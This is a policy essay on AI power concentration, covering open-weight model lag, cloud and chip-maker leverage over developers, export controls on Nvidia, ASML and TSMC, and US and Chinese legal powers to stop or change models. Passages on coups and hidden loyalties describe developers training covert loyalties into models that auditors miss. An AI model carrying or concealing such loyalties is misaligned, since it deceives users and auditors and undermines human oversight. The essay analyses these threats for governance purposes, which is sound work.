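How far open-weight models lag matters because their release permanently ends exclusivity. Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. If the open-weight model must score higher than the model it is catching up with, the lag is six months. Epoch thinks both figures may be too low, because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best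 models. An early version of Mythos Preview appears in Epoch's data without a score. The index is therefore least informative about the models that are central to a theory of exclusive access.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the top open-weight model in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Starting from a fix is easier than starting from nothing, because the fix reveals where the flaw is. Even so, anyone with enough hardware can download the model and attempt such attacks without Anthropic's or OpenAI's approval.

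### Rented machines and employees who object

Running millions of copies of a model requires data centres, and most developers rent at least some of theirs. Even Mythos Preview was available to selected customers through Google Cloud, whose owner develops competing models. A host could disconnect the servers if it discovered preparations for a coup. No outside host could do this to Google, which owns the machines as well as the model.

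Employees are a more immediate obstacle because they can refuse an order, resign, or warn a regulator. An employee who leaked the weights would end the developer's exclusive access at once. Training a hidden loyalty into the model is also risky while it takes a team of engineers, because any of them could reveal it.

Forethought wants to strengthen this check with legal protection for whistleblowers, review of training code by several people, and work divided so that no single team controls all of it. Its researchers don't expect the check to survive without such help, because employees would struggle to stop a determined chief executive from getting unrestricted access, and a company whose AI does the research may have few employees left who know what is happening. Insiders therefore offer the most protection now, when models are least able to support a coup.

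### What a few months could be worth

The main answer to the evidence of short leads is that the value of a lead depends on how much progress the leader makes during it. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival when its AI begins to speed up its research fivefold. In the next six months, it makes as much progress as it would previously have made in 30. The rival, still working at the old pace, only reaches the level the leader had when the speedup began. The lead is still six months on the calendar, but the gap in capability has grown from six months' worth of progress at the old pace to 30.

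On Epoch's index, open-weight models trailed by 8 points in early 2026, or six months on the stricter test. If progress were five times as fast, the same six-month lag would be a gap of 40 points, more than the entire rise of about 35 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the lag were instead the median seven weeks, the same acceleration would produce a gap equal to about eight months of progress at the current pace, a considerable but much less alarming advantage.

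The fivefold speed-up is only an illustration, and it is disputed whether automated research can produce it. The calculation also assumes that the rival gets no help from copying the leader and that the leader has enough compute to keep going. If either assumption fails, the gap is smaller.

A large gap must also last long enough to be used. Hacking could take only days, but it would give an intruder control of a country only if the country's army already relied on machines the intruder could take over. Building weapons in secret requires factories, and winning power through elections requires waiting for one. A six-month gap suits hacking far better than the other two.

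Hidden loyalties depend less on how long a developer stays ahead. A developer could insert one while it was ahead, sell the model, and keep its influence over the copies already in use even after losing its lead. That influence would then depend on customers not replacing the model, and on rivals with equally good AI not finding the loyalty that earlier auditors had missed.

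## What can chip makers and cloud providers do to developers?

The estimate of what a six-month lead could be worth assumed that the leading developer has enough compute to continue its work. Most developers depend on other companies for that compute. A supplier that can interrupt training could shorten a developer's lead, and a supplier that can credibly threaten to interrupt it might get concessions in return for not doing so.

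### Why hardware is easier to control than software

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute gives a firmer hold over AI than data, algorithms or skilled people do, because it has four properties.

Compute is detectable because the buildings where developers train leading models can cover several football fields and draw a great deal of power. Satellite images probably show most of these buildings, although some could be underground or inside other industrial plants. The images don't show which model is running in a building, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all.

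Compute is also excludable, so its owner can stop others from using it. A chip doing one customer's work can't do another's at the same time, and an owner who discovers hackers can cut off their access. Access to algorithms is harder to control. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

Compute is quantifiable because an owner can count the chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. A regulator can set a threshold for large training runs and check a developer's claims against it. Nobody can measure a research team's talent that way. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, and new suppliers take a long time to appear.

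Sastry and colleagues write mainly for policymakers, who could use these properties to see who is building what, steer compute towards beneficial projects and enforce rules. Some of the mechanisms they discuss would build control into the hardware, for example by limiting how many chips can work together or requiring several parties to approve a training run. Some of these ideas still need basic research. But a private owner could use these properties just as well as a government, and the paper lists concentration of power among the risks of governing AI through compute.

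### What a cloud provider can see and switch off

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud companies help regulate AI much as banks help fight money laundering. It assigns them four roles and assesses how much of each was technically feasible in 2024.

| Role | What the provider can see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Securing systems | Who enters the building and what reaches the network | An intruder's access |
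| Keeping records | Who the customer is, what it pays and how much hardware it uses | Nothing directly |
| Verifying | Whether a large job is training or inference, and roughly how many operations it takes | Nothing directly, but it can report a false declaration |
| Enforcing | Whatever the other roles turn up, plus tips from the authorities | A customer's account, but not yet one particular model |

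Providers already collect much of this information to bill customers and keep their machines running. Their security is probably good enough to stop opportunistic attackers, but not experts with money and patience. Providers cannot see which material went into training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless they read the developer's code or data. A technique called confidential computing might one day let developers prove such things without revealing the code.

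The blind spot matters most when a cloud provider wants to change a model. Suppose the provider told a developer to make its model more favourable to the provider's products. The provider's monitoring would not show whether the developer had obeyed. The provider would have to question the model as any customer can, and the developer might comply only on questions it expected the provider to ask.

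A developer can also divide its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it. *Governing Through the Cloud* therefore recommends that providers report in a standard form, which would let a regulator combine their reports.

A host can use these tools without a regulator. It can write rules about AI development into its terms of service and enforce them by slowing a developer's job, taking away some of the machines or closing the account. The paper presents this as responsible self-regulation, but a host could use the same clauses for commercial ends.

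### What a chip maker can do

A chip maker has power over a developer's future orders. When demand exceeds supply, the maker decides who waits. If it can deliver 100,000 processors a quarter and two developers each order 100,000 at the same price, it can make one wait three months longer than the other. Leads at the frontier often last only weeks, so the order of delivery could decide which developer is ahead.

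AI chips have been scarce. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law, obtained internal documents from three cloud companies and two developers. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the FTC's report, quotes one cloud company's complaint that a few large customers on steep discounts were hoarding processors. In late 2023 developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. This is not evidence that Nvidia used the shortage to reward or punish anyone. Doing so would also be risky for Nvidia, because it depends on a handful of large customers.

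A chip maker can also gain influence over a customer by buying its shares, which gives the customer more money to spend on chips. Nvidia owns shares in CoreWeave, one of OpenAI's cloud providers, and so has helped to finance a competitor to the hyperscalers that design their own chips. It is hard to separate the influence that comes from owning shares from the influence that comes from the customer's hope of further investment. This influence weakens once the customer can raise money elsewhere.

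The third lever is software. Programmers run AI on Nvidia's chips using its CUDA platform, which works only with Nvidia hardware. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite the code that deals directly with the chips. Amazon's equivalent, Neuron, works only with Amazon's chips, so a developer that switches from CUDA to Neuron becomes tied to Amazon instead.

Large developers can do this work for several kinds of chip. Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and processors from Nvidia and AMD, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. A small company might not have enough engineers to support even two kinds of chip.

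The hyperscalers' own chips weaken Nvidia, but much of the leverage it loses passes to the hyperscalers. At least one cloud company in the FTC study saw its partnership as a way to ensure that a major developer did not train only on a competitor's chips. Developers also help design these chips, as Anthropic does with Amazon's Trainium. A developer that relies on them may depend on one company for the processor, the programming tools and the data center.

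### Contracts between clouds and developers

OpenAI gets its compute mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). The FTC examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In these deals, the cloud companies invested billions of dollars in exchange for equity or rights to revenue, and the developers promised to spend a large part of the money on the investor's cloud.

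Some of the terms reached well beyond renting servers:

- At least one developer could not release a new model on its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud.
- At least one cloud company was entitled to advance notice of important decisions.
- At least one could use the outputs of its partner's models, and planned to train its own models on them.

FTC staff did not decide whether any of this was illegal or harmed competition, and the companies' documents run only to September 2024. The study also shows how long a developer can take to change cloud providers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and a note in its public code suggests that the move was still under way 17 months later.

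Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since loosened. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud business in late 2025, while OpenAI said it would spend $250 billion on Azure. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI's products still launch on Azure first, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft also remains a major shareholder, receives a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, and has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032.

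The licence may help Microsoft more in a dispute than its servers do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that his company had the rights and the people to carry on if OpenAI disappeared. In the terms of the earlier bargaining example, the licence improves Microsoft's outside option. It also gives Microsoft some power to direct OpenAI's models inside its own products, but this is a deployer's power, which any other licensee would also have.

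Amazon has become a second large supplier to OpenAI. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* reports that in February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion contract with Amazon. Anthropic disclosed its commitments in October 2026, when it filed to go public. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* gives the minimum payments Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the machines.

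| Developer | Cloud company | Promised spending | Cloud company's stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Major shareholder |
| OpenAI | Amazon | $138 billion | Up to $50 billion agreed |
| Anthropic | Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | Investor |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | About 9 percent |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Investor |

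Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for more TPU capacity, which Google and other providers would deliver from 2028 to 2031. In January 2025 the FTC described Google's chips as available only through Google's own cloud, but that restriction seems to be weakening.

### What would happen if a host pulled the plug?

Anthropic spreads its work over several hosts, and no more than about a third of its compute spending goes on serving customers. Tom's Hardware calculates from the filing that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. About $2.38 billion went on paying customers and at most $0.64 billion on free users, leaving at least $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use.

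Suppose one host supplied 40 percent of that compute and disconnected all of it. (Anthropic doesn't publish the real shares.) The remaining compute would be worth $5.37 billion at the same prices. Anthropic could still serve all its customers and have $2.35 billion worth of compute left for its other work, about 60 percent less than before. Most customers might notice little, but Anthropic's next model would be delayed.

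The calculation is optimistic because it assumes every machine can do every job. Software written for Trainium has to be adapted before it runs on a TPU, and some customers would lose service in the meantime. Anthropic would also struggle to replace the lost capacity. According to its filing, customer demand consistently exceeds the available compute, and the company links its recent results to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier. A year of slower research could seriously hurt a developer in a close race.

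A cut-off would also hurt the host. Amazon would damage its investment of about $18 billion in Anthropic as well as the $110 billion contract. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also earn fees by selling Claude to their own cloud customers. These sales brought in 48 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 percent in 2023, so a host could hurt Anthropic by dropping Claude from its catalogue while still supplying it with computing power. But customers who wanted Claude might then move to another cloud.

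How much the host loses depends on the market for compute. One cloud company told its managers that if its AI partner defaulted, it could resell the machines or use them itself. Either option would limit its losses while compute is scarce. If demand fell, the host would be left with data centres it could not fill and would depend more on its remaining customers.

A fall in demand would hurt the developer as well. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while it stays bound to its suppliers. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026. Anthropic has $131 billion in cash, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which would cover little more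 than a year of such payments. A developer that had to ask its suppliers to postpone payments would find it hard to refuse their requests about its models.

### Obedience, or money and delay?

The terms made public so far are mostly commercial. The cloud companies got fees, shares, early access to products and information about a competitor's business. The FTC found that one of them also had input into some of its partner's affairs, but redacted which affairs. Nothing in the published terms lets a cloud company decide what a model outputs to its users. The shareholdings don't appear to do so either. According to press reports cited by the FTC, Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic had no voting rights, and thezvi reads the 2026 filing as leaving Anthropic's founders largely in control.

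Contracts would not record private pressure from a host, so they can't rule it out. Such pressure would be most likely to work if the demand were small. A developer in the middle of a training run might agree to delay a product or drop a feature that competed with the host's, because changing hosts would cost more. It would have much more reason to resist an order to deceive its users, because the deception could drive them away and an employee might expose it.

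Start-ups are easier to pressure. In 2023 one cloud company admitted internally that it could not serve a growing number of them, because they needed processors in short bursts and couldn't commit to long contracts. A start-up that could find only one provider might accept almost any terms, but the provider would then have influence over a model that few people used.

Several hosts would probably have to refuse service together to force a major change on OpenAI or Anthropic. The hosts compete for the same contracts, and an agreement to boycott a developer could bring an antitrust case. A government with authority over all of them could order the refusal without such an agreement.

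## Do semiconductor chokepoints empower chip firms or states?

Governments can give orders to chip makers and toolmakers as well as to hosts. In November 2026 about 600,000 of Nvidia's H200 processors were waiting in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Nvidia and Chinese internet companies both wanted the sales to go ahead, and Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that the US government had approved sales to ten Chinese companies. Despite dominating the market, Nvidia could not deliver the chips because the Chinese government had not approved large imports.

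### How a state takes over a firm's position

The simplest way for a state to control a chokepoint is to require firms in its jurisdiction to get export licences, which officials can grant, refuse, delay or make conditional. By licensing ASML's exports, the Dutch government decides who may buy a machine that no other firm makes, without needing to know how to build one.

The United States has two legal grounds for controlling products made by foreign firms. Under the first, if American components make up more than a set share of a foreign product's value, exporting it to certain places requires an American licence. The second, the foreign direct product rule, can cover goods with no American parts if the manufacturer used certain American technology or software, or a plant whose essential equipment was made with that technology or software. The United States applied this rule to the Chinese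 company Huawei in 2020 and to advanced AI chips in October 2022. Because TSMC's factories use American tools, the rule reaches chips that the Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan.

In November 2026 the US Commerce Department extended its export controls to cover how chips are used after delivery. A Malaysian data centre that owns Nvidia chips, for example, would need an American licence to rent a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule applies even if the chips were delivered before the Chinese company became a customer.

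The department may have exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the agency responsible had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules. The agency had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority.

### Who wanted what, and who got it?

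| Episode | Who wanted what | Who could refuse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's first EUV machine for China, 2019 | ASML wanted to sell it, Washington to stop it | The Dutch government | The machine never shipped |
| Older ASML machines, 2023–24 | Washington wanted controls, the Dutch their own licensing | Both governments | The Dutch adopted matching controls |
| Nvidia's H20, 2025 | Nvidia wanted sales, Washington a share of them | Washington and Beijing | Beijing told companies to stop buying |
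| Nvidia's H200, 2025–26 | Nvidia and Chinese companies wanted to trade | Washington and Beijing | Some sales, then a halt |
| Nexperia, 2025–26 | The Dutch wanted to keep technology in Europe, the Chinese owner to keep control | The Dutch at headquarters, China at the factory | A divided company |
| Rare earths, 2025–26 | Beijing wanted wider controls, Washington continued supply | Beijing over minerals, Washington over tariffs and software | Both sides suspended measures |

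### Nvidia needs two governments' permission

The American controls of October 2022 restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchange data with other chips, so a designer could comply by slowing that connection while keeping a powerful processor. A year later the Commerce Department switched to performance density, or processing power relative to chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes. Nvidia then designed the H20, a weaker chip that met the new limits.

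Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?* (2025) reports that China's share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 26 percent in 2021 to 13 percent in 2024, even as sales there rose from $7.1 billion to $17.1 billion. Export controls kept the best chips from Chinese customers, but Nvidia could still earn more than before by selling them weaker ones.

In August 2025 the Trump administration reportedly agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Beijing then told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia chips, citing security concerns. *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* (The Decoder) reports that this left about 700,000 H20 chips idle and that Nvidia stopped making them.

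That December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, for a 25 percent payment. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H200 AI Chip Exports To China Finally Approved* notes that he kept the newer Blackwell chips off the list. The Commerce Department published the rule on 15 January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) sets out its main conditions:

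- Officials review each application individually, where they previously presumed a refusal.
- Shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips.
- Sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.

Washington collects the 25 percent as a tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing, on their way from Taiwan to China.

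Beijing let several large internet companies have about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family to China in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. The tariff would have raised $600 million if it had applied to that full amount. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that the company gave no reason, so it is unclear how much Beijing's restrictions, scrutiny in Washington or Nvidia's own calculations contributed.

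Washington gave Nvidia permission to sell the H200 to China, but never Blackwell. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December that the annual defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The bill had not yet become law.

Beijing, which had no comparable chip to withhold, prevailed by controlling access to its market, and it overruled its own companies to do so. Chinese developers bore much of the cost of this policy, which was meant to make the country less dependent on American technology. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan, or about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier.

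### ASML and the Dutch licence

In 2019, Washington could not itself block ASML's sale of an EUV machine to China because the machine contained too few American parts. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against new legislation, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo therefore took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, and officials showed the Dutch an American intelligence assessment. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) also describes heavy American pressure before the Dutch government blocked the sale. ASML had a monopoly and a willing buyer, but its own government could still stop the sale.

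Chinese chip makers turned to deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the older generation. In 2023 the Dutch government began requiring export licences for the most advanced of these. That October the United States separately restricted two less advanced models, the 1970i and 1980i, because they contained American parts. ASML then had to satisfy two governments, and Dutch members of parliament asked what this meant for their country's sovereignty. In September 2024 the Dutch government took back licensing of both models but kept the controls Washington wanted. Its new rules used the American wording on lithography, as tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova* reports.

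The proposed MATCH Act would test how far that cooperation goes. It would give allies a limited time to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking tools before the United States imposed its own. The Dutch government calls this "unacceptable", according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). An earlier version of the act would have banned servicing restricted machines in China, but the version prepared for the defence bill in December would allow it with American permission.

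A ban on servicing would hurt China's two largest memory-chip makers sooner than a ban on new sales, because they have already bought enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. Without ASML's maintenance, the share of usable chips would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. But ASML's finance chief estimates that a full servicing ban could cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent. Under decrees China adopted in 2026, ASML could also face heavy penalties there if it broke contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

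### Nexperia splits in two

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and other products, and none of its factories is a chokepoint for advanced AI. Its case is relevant because the Dutch government tried to control a company whose production spanned more than one country.

Nexperia is a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. In late September 2025 the Dutch government took effective control of it on national security grounds. In October a court in Amsterdam suspended its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, and put the voting rights of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent administration. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and Honda had to halt production of some cars, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. Beijing lifted the block after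 Trump and Xi Jinping met in late October, and the Dutch government gave up its own control in November.

The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the judges ordered an investigation into the company's management. Meanwhile, the Chinese unit accused the Dutch headquarters of stopping deliveries of wafers, the silicon discs from which the unit makes finished chips. Headquarters said the unit had ignored its instructions. According to Cybernews' *Nexperia takes Wingtech and founder to court over alleged $2B damages*, headquarters also accuses the Chinese branches of setting up an independent supply chain.

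Wingtech sued in China in June under a law against foreign sanctions. In November, a Dutch court ordered it to withdraw some of its claims there, with penalties of up to €300 million. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports Wingtech's reply that the ruling had no legal effect in China. Global Times is Chinese state media, but here it is only quoting Wingtech's legal position.

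The Dutch authorities could decide who managed the headquarters, but they couldn't enforce their orders at a factory in China. Wingtech could resist them because another government protected it.

### Rare earths and retaliation

China's strongest reply to American chip controls was to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them. On 9 October it announced a much wider system. A company outside China would have needed Beijing's permission to export a product containing more than 0.1 percent Chinese rare-earth material, or one made with Chinese technology for extracting or processing the metals (Antena 3, *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*). The rule follows much the same logic as the American controls on foreign products.

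Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods and a ban on exports of critical software. After he and Xi met in South Korea, China suspended the October measures for a year but kept the April licence requirements. The United States reportedly agreed to delay a rule that would have extended export restrictions to subsidiaries half owned by companies on its blacklist, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). In November 2026 China extended its pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while the two governments negotiated.

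Retaliation won China lower tariffs and a delay in one American rule, but not the Blackwell chips. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that when Washington restricted remote access a year later, China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures without specifying them. A threat to withhold minerals may work better against rules Washington considers negotiable than against those it considers central to its security.

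### What the firms can bargain with

Nvidia's lobbying in Washington is the best evidence that chip firms have power. In 2025 it led a campaign, backed by the White House, to remove the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. The act would have given American companies first claim on AI chips that Nvidia wanted to sell to China. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists. The H200 decision also followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who argued that keeping American chips out of China would help Chinese chip makers.

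Lobbying only partly explains the decision. Trade talks with Beijing preceded it, and some officials had independently come to think that sweeping bans were speeding up Chinese chip design, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Nvidia's influence also depended heavily on Huang's relationship with Trump. Huang lost his post for 11 days in November 2026, after a scandal that raised questions about Nvidia's export compliance, and Trump helped to bring him back. By then both parties in Congress were moving towards tougher rules.

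Firms also have technical knowledge that governments need to write workable rules. An industry group that included Nvidia had said that tracking chips after export was untested and might be technically infeasible. In late 2026, with Congress close to requiring some kind of tracking, Nvidia announced that smaller cloud companies outside the United States would have to install Nvidia software that can report a processor's location. Officials had depended on the industry's account of what was possible, and that account changed when a legal requirement was near. The earlier doubts may have been right at the time, since the technology may have improved in the meantime.

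The threat of lost sales is strongest when a firm has idle capacity. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November restrictions could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year. Nvidia expected no effect on total revenue because it had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. If other customers will buy every chip that China can't, the government can ban the sales at little cost to Nvidia. ASML has a stronger complaint, since China provided 19 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Those sales also help pay for the research that keeps it ahead of Chinese competitors.

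Moving abroad gives chip firms limited protection from state control. ASML could avoid needing a Dutch export licence by leaving the Netherlands, but its machines would still contain American parts, which could leave them subject to US export controls. A chip designer that moved to Singapore would still need a factory equipped with American tools. Relocation works better when it puts production beyond the reach of every government that objects, which the Dutch side accuses Nexperia's Chinese branches of attempting.

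### How customers get round the controls

For several years Chinese companies could avoid the chip controls by renting computing power. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel described ByteDance as one of the largest customers of Oracle, Google and other clouds. He also estimated that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Chinese companies used much of this capacity. Washington restricted exports of the chips in 2022 but did not impose its broad licensing rule on remote access until November 2026.

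Smuggling is the other route. Sellers in mainland China offered servers with Blackwell chips, which American rules keep out of the country, for more than 20 million yuan each. The high price suggests the controls make these chips scarce but not unobtainable. A developer that needs a few servers can buy them at this price, but equipping a large data centre this way would be very expensive.

Chinese factories have also found a partial substitute for EUV machines, by exposing each wafer several times on DUV machines. Industry insiders estimate that about 40 percent of the resulting chips are usable, compared with the usual 80, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026). At that rate, a factory needs two wafers to match the usual output of one, and the extra exposures add further cost. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can still make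 Huawei's AI processors this way, though one analyst thinks the factories cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

Controls also create demand for Chinese replacements. Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A ban on servicing could speed this up if local companies hired ASML's former staff and took its machines apart to learn from them. The Dutch refusal in 2019 has hindered China's most advanced chipmaking for seven years, but each further restriction gives China more reason to develop a way round it.

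### Taiwan hosts TSMC but doesn't control its order book

If Taiwan's government stopped TSMC's exports, very few customers could find another manufacturer. Yet the US and Chinese governments decided whether TSMC-made H200 chips went to China, and the US required the chips to pass through the United States first.

American rules also restrict TSMC's dealings with other customers. Under the November 2026 rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips they make unless the designer has a recognised status. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that designers based in Taiwan can qualify automatically, but those based in Israel cannot. TSMC therefore needs an American licence to deliver a covered chip it makes for an Israeli start-up without that status.

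Taiwan could object, but it is in a poor position to do so. TSMC depends on American technology and ASML's machines, and much of its business comes from American companies. Because Taiwan also relies on the United States for weapons and help deterring China, which claims the island, stopping exports would harm its most important supporter.

Its leverage therefore works better for deterrence than for everyday bargaining. Other governments have a strong reason to prevent a war or blockade that would stop TSMC's production, because they could not replace it quickly. An attacker that captured the factories would still need foreign parts, software and servicing to keep them running. Customers worried about a war might prefer that TSMC move more of its advanced production abroad, but that would weaken this protection.

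### When state authority is enough

A state can usually stop a firm from making a sale if it has jurisdiction over the firm, a part or tool the firm can't do without, or a market the firm needs. If the crucial step takes place in an ally's territory, the state needs that ally's consent, as Washington did with EUV, and may have to apply pressure to get it. The state is in a stronger position when the firm can sell the same product elsewhere, because the firm then loses little revenue by complying.

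States have much less authority when they need something to happen beyond their borders. The US government can license an export but cannot make China accept it, and a Dutch court can replace a chief executive but still fail to get a Chinese factory to cooperate. In those cases, the firm's best defence is usually another government, which makes its own demands in return for protection.

Firms have the most influence before a government decides, especially when officials disagree or need firms' help to design a rule. Afterwards, a firm can still look for a product the rule allows. No firm in these episodes openly defied every government with authority over it and succeeded.

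## Which legal powers let a government stop, claim or redirect AI?

The export rules that kept Nvidia's chips out of China can also apply to a trained model and the people who use it. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used these rules to cut off access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest public model, three days after its release. In February the Pentagon had tried to make Anthropic lift two limits on military use of its models, but Anthropic refused. The outcomes differed partly because American law gives the government much clearer authority to stop an AI service than to change what the service does.

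### Five things a government might order

| Aim | Main US authority | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Block access | Export Control Reform Act (2018), International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | Needs a foreign person, place or interest |
| Jump the queue | Defense Production Act (1950) | Must serve national defence, and Congress must keep renewing the power |
| Demand information | Defense Production Act | The same |
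| Take property | Selective Service Act (1948), Communications Act (1934) | Needs a refused military order, or a war or threat of war, and the owner must receive compensation |
| Change a model | No statute written for the purpose | Untested |

**Blocking access.** The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it a letter, without publishing a rule. Its regulations also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of these decisions from the usual procedure for suing a federal agency, so a company that sues has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

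The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a US president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat prohibit transactions in which foreigners have an interest. It doesn't let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and in 2020 two federal judges relied on that exemption when they halted restrictions on the video app TikTok. No court has decided whether a chatbot's answers qualify as informational materials.

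Under the Defense Production Act, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Suppose a cloud company has promised a developer 10,000 processors, and the army places a priority order for 4,000 of them. The developer would get 6,000 and wait for the rest, and it couldn't claim damages from the cloud company for the delay. Most of the act's powers are temporary. Congress's 2018 renewal ran until 30 September 2025, so using them after that date requires a further extension to be in force.

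**Demanding information.** The same act lets the government require reports and issue subpoenas. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

**Taking property.** The 1948 act lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for articles or materials that the armed forces need. The 1934 act lets him close or take control of wire communications facilities once he has proclaimed that there is a war or a threat of war. Congress wrote these laws with factories and telephone exchanges in mind. A government lawyer could argue that a model is an "article", or that a data centre is a communications facility, but no court has heard either argument.

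### What President Truman could not do

A president without a suitable statute is in a weak position. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. Less than eight weeks later, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Congress had previously decided against giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes.

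Courts still use the test from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action conflicts with what Congress wants. An order to seize a developer's weights because the president thinks them too important for private hands would probably fall into the second or third category. Officials can argue that an export order belongs in the first, which helps explain why they chose one.

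### China, the European Union and Britain

Chinese law gives officials a routine way to change models. Under rules from 2023, a company offering generative AI to the public must stop any illegal output it finds and correct the problem, for example by training the model further. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors on request. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian resources. A Chinese developer is also far less likely than an American one to defeat the government in court.

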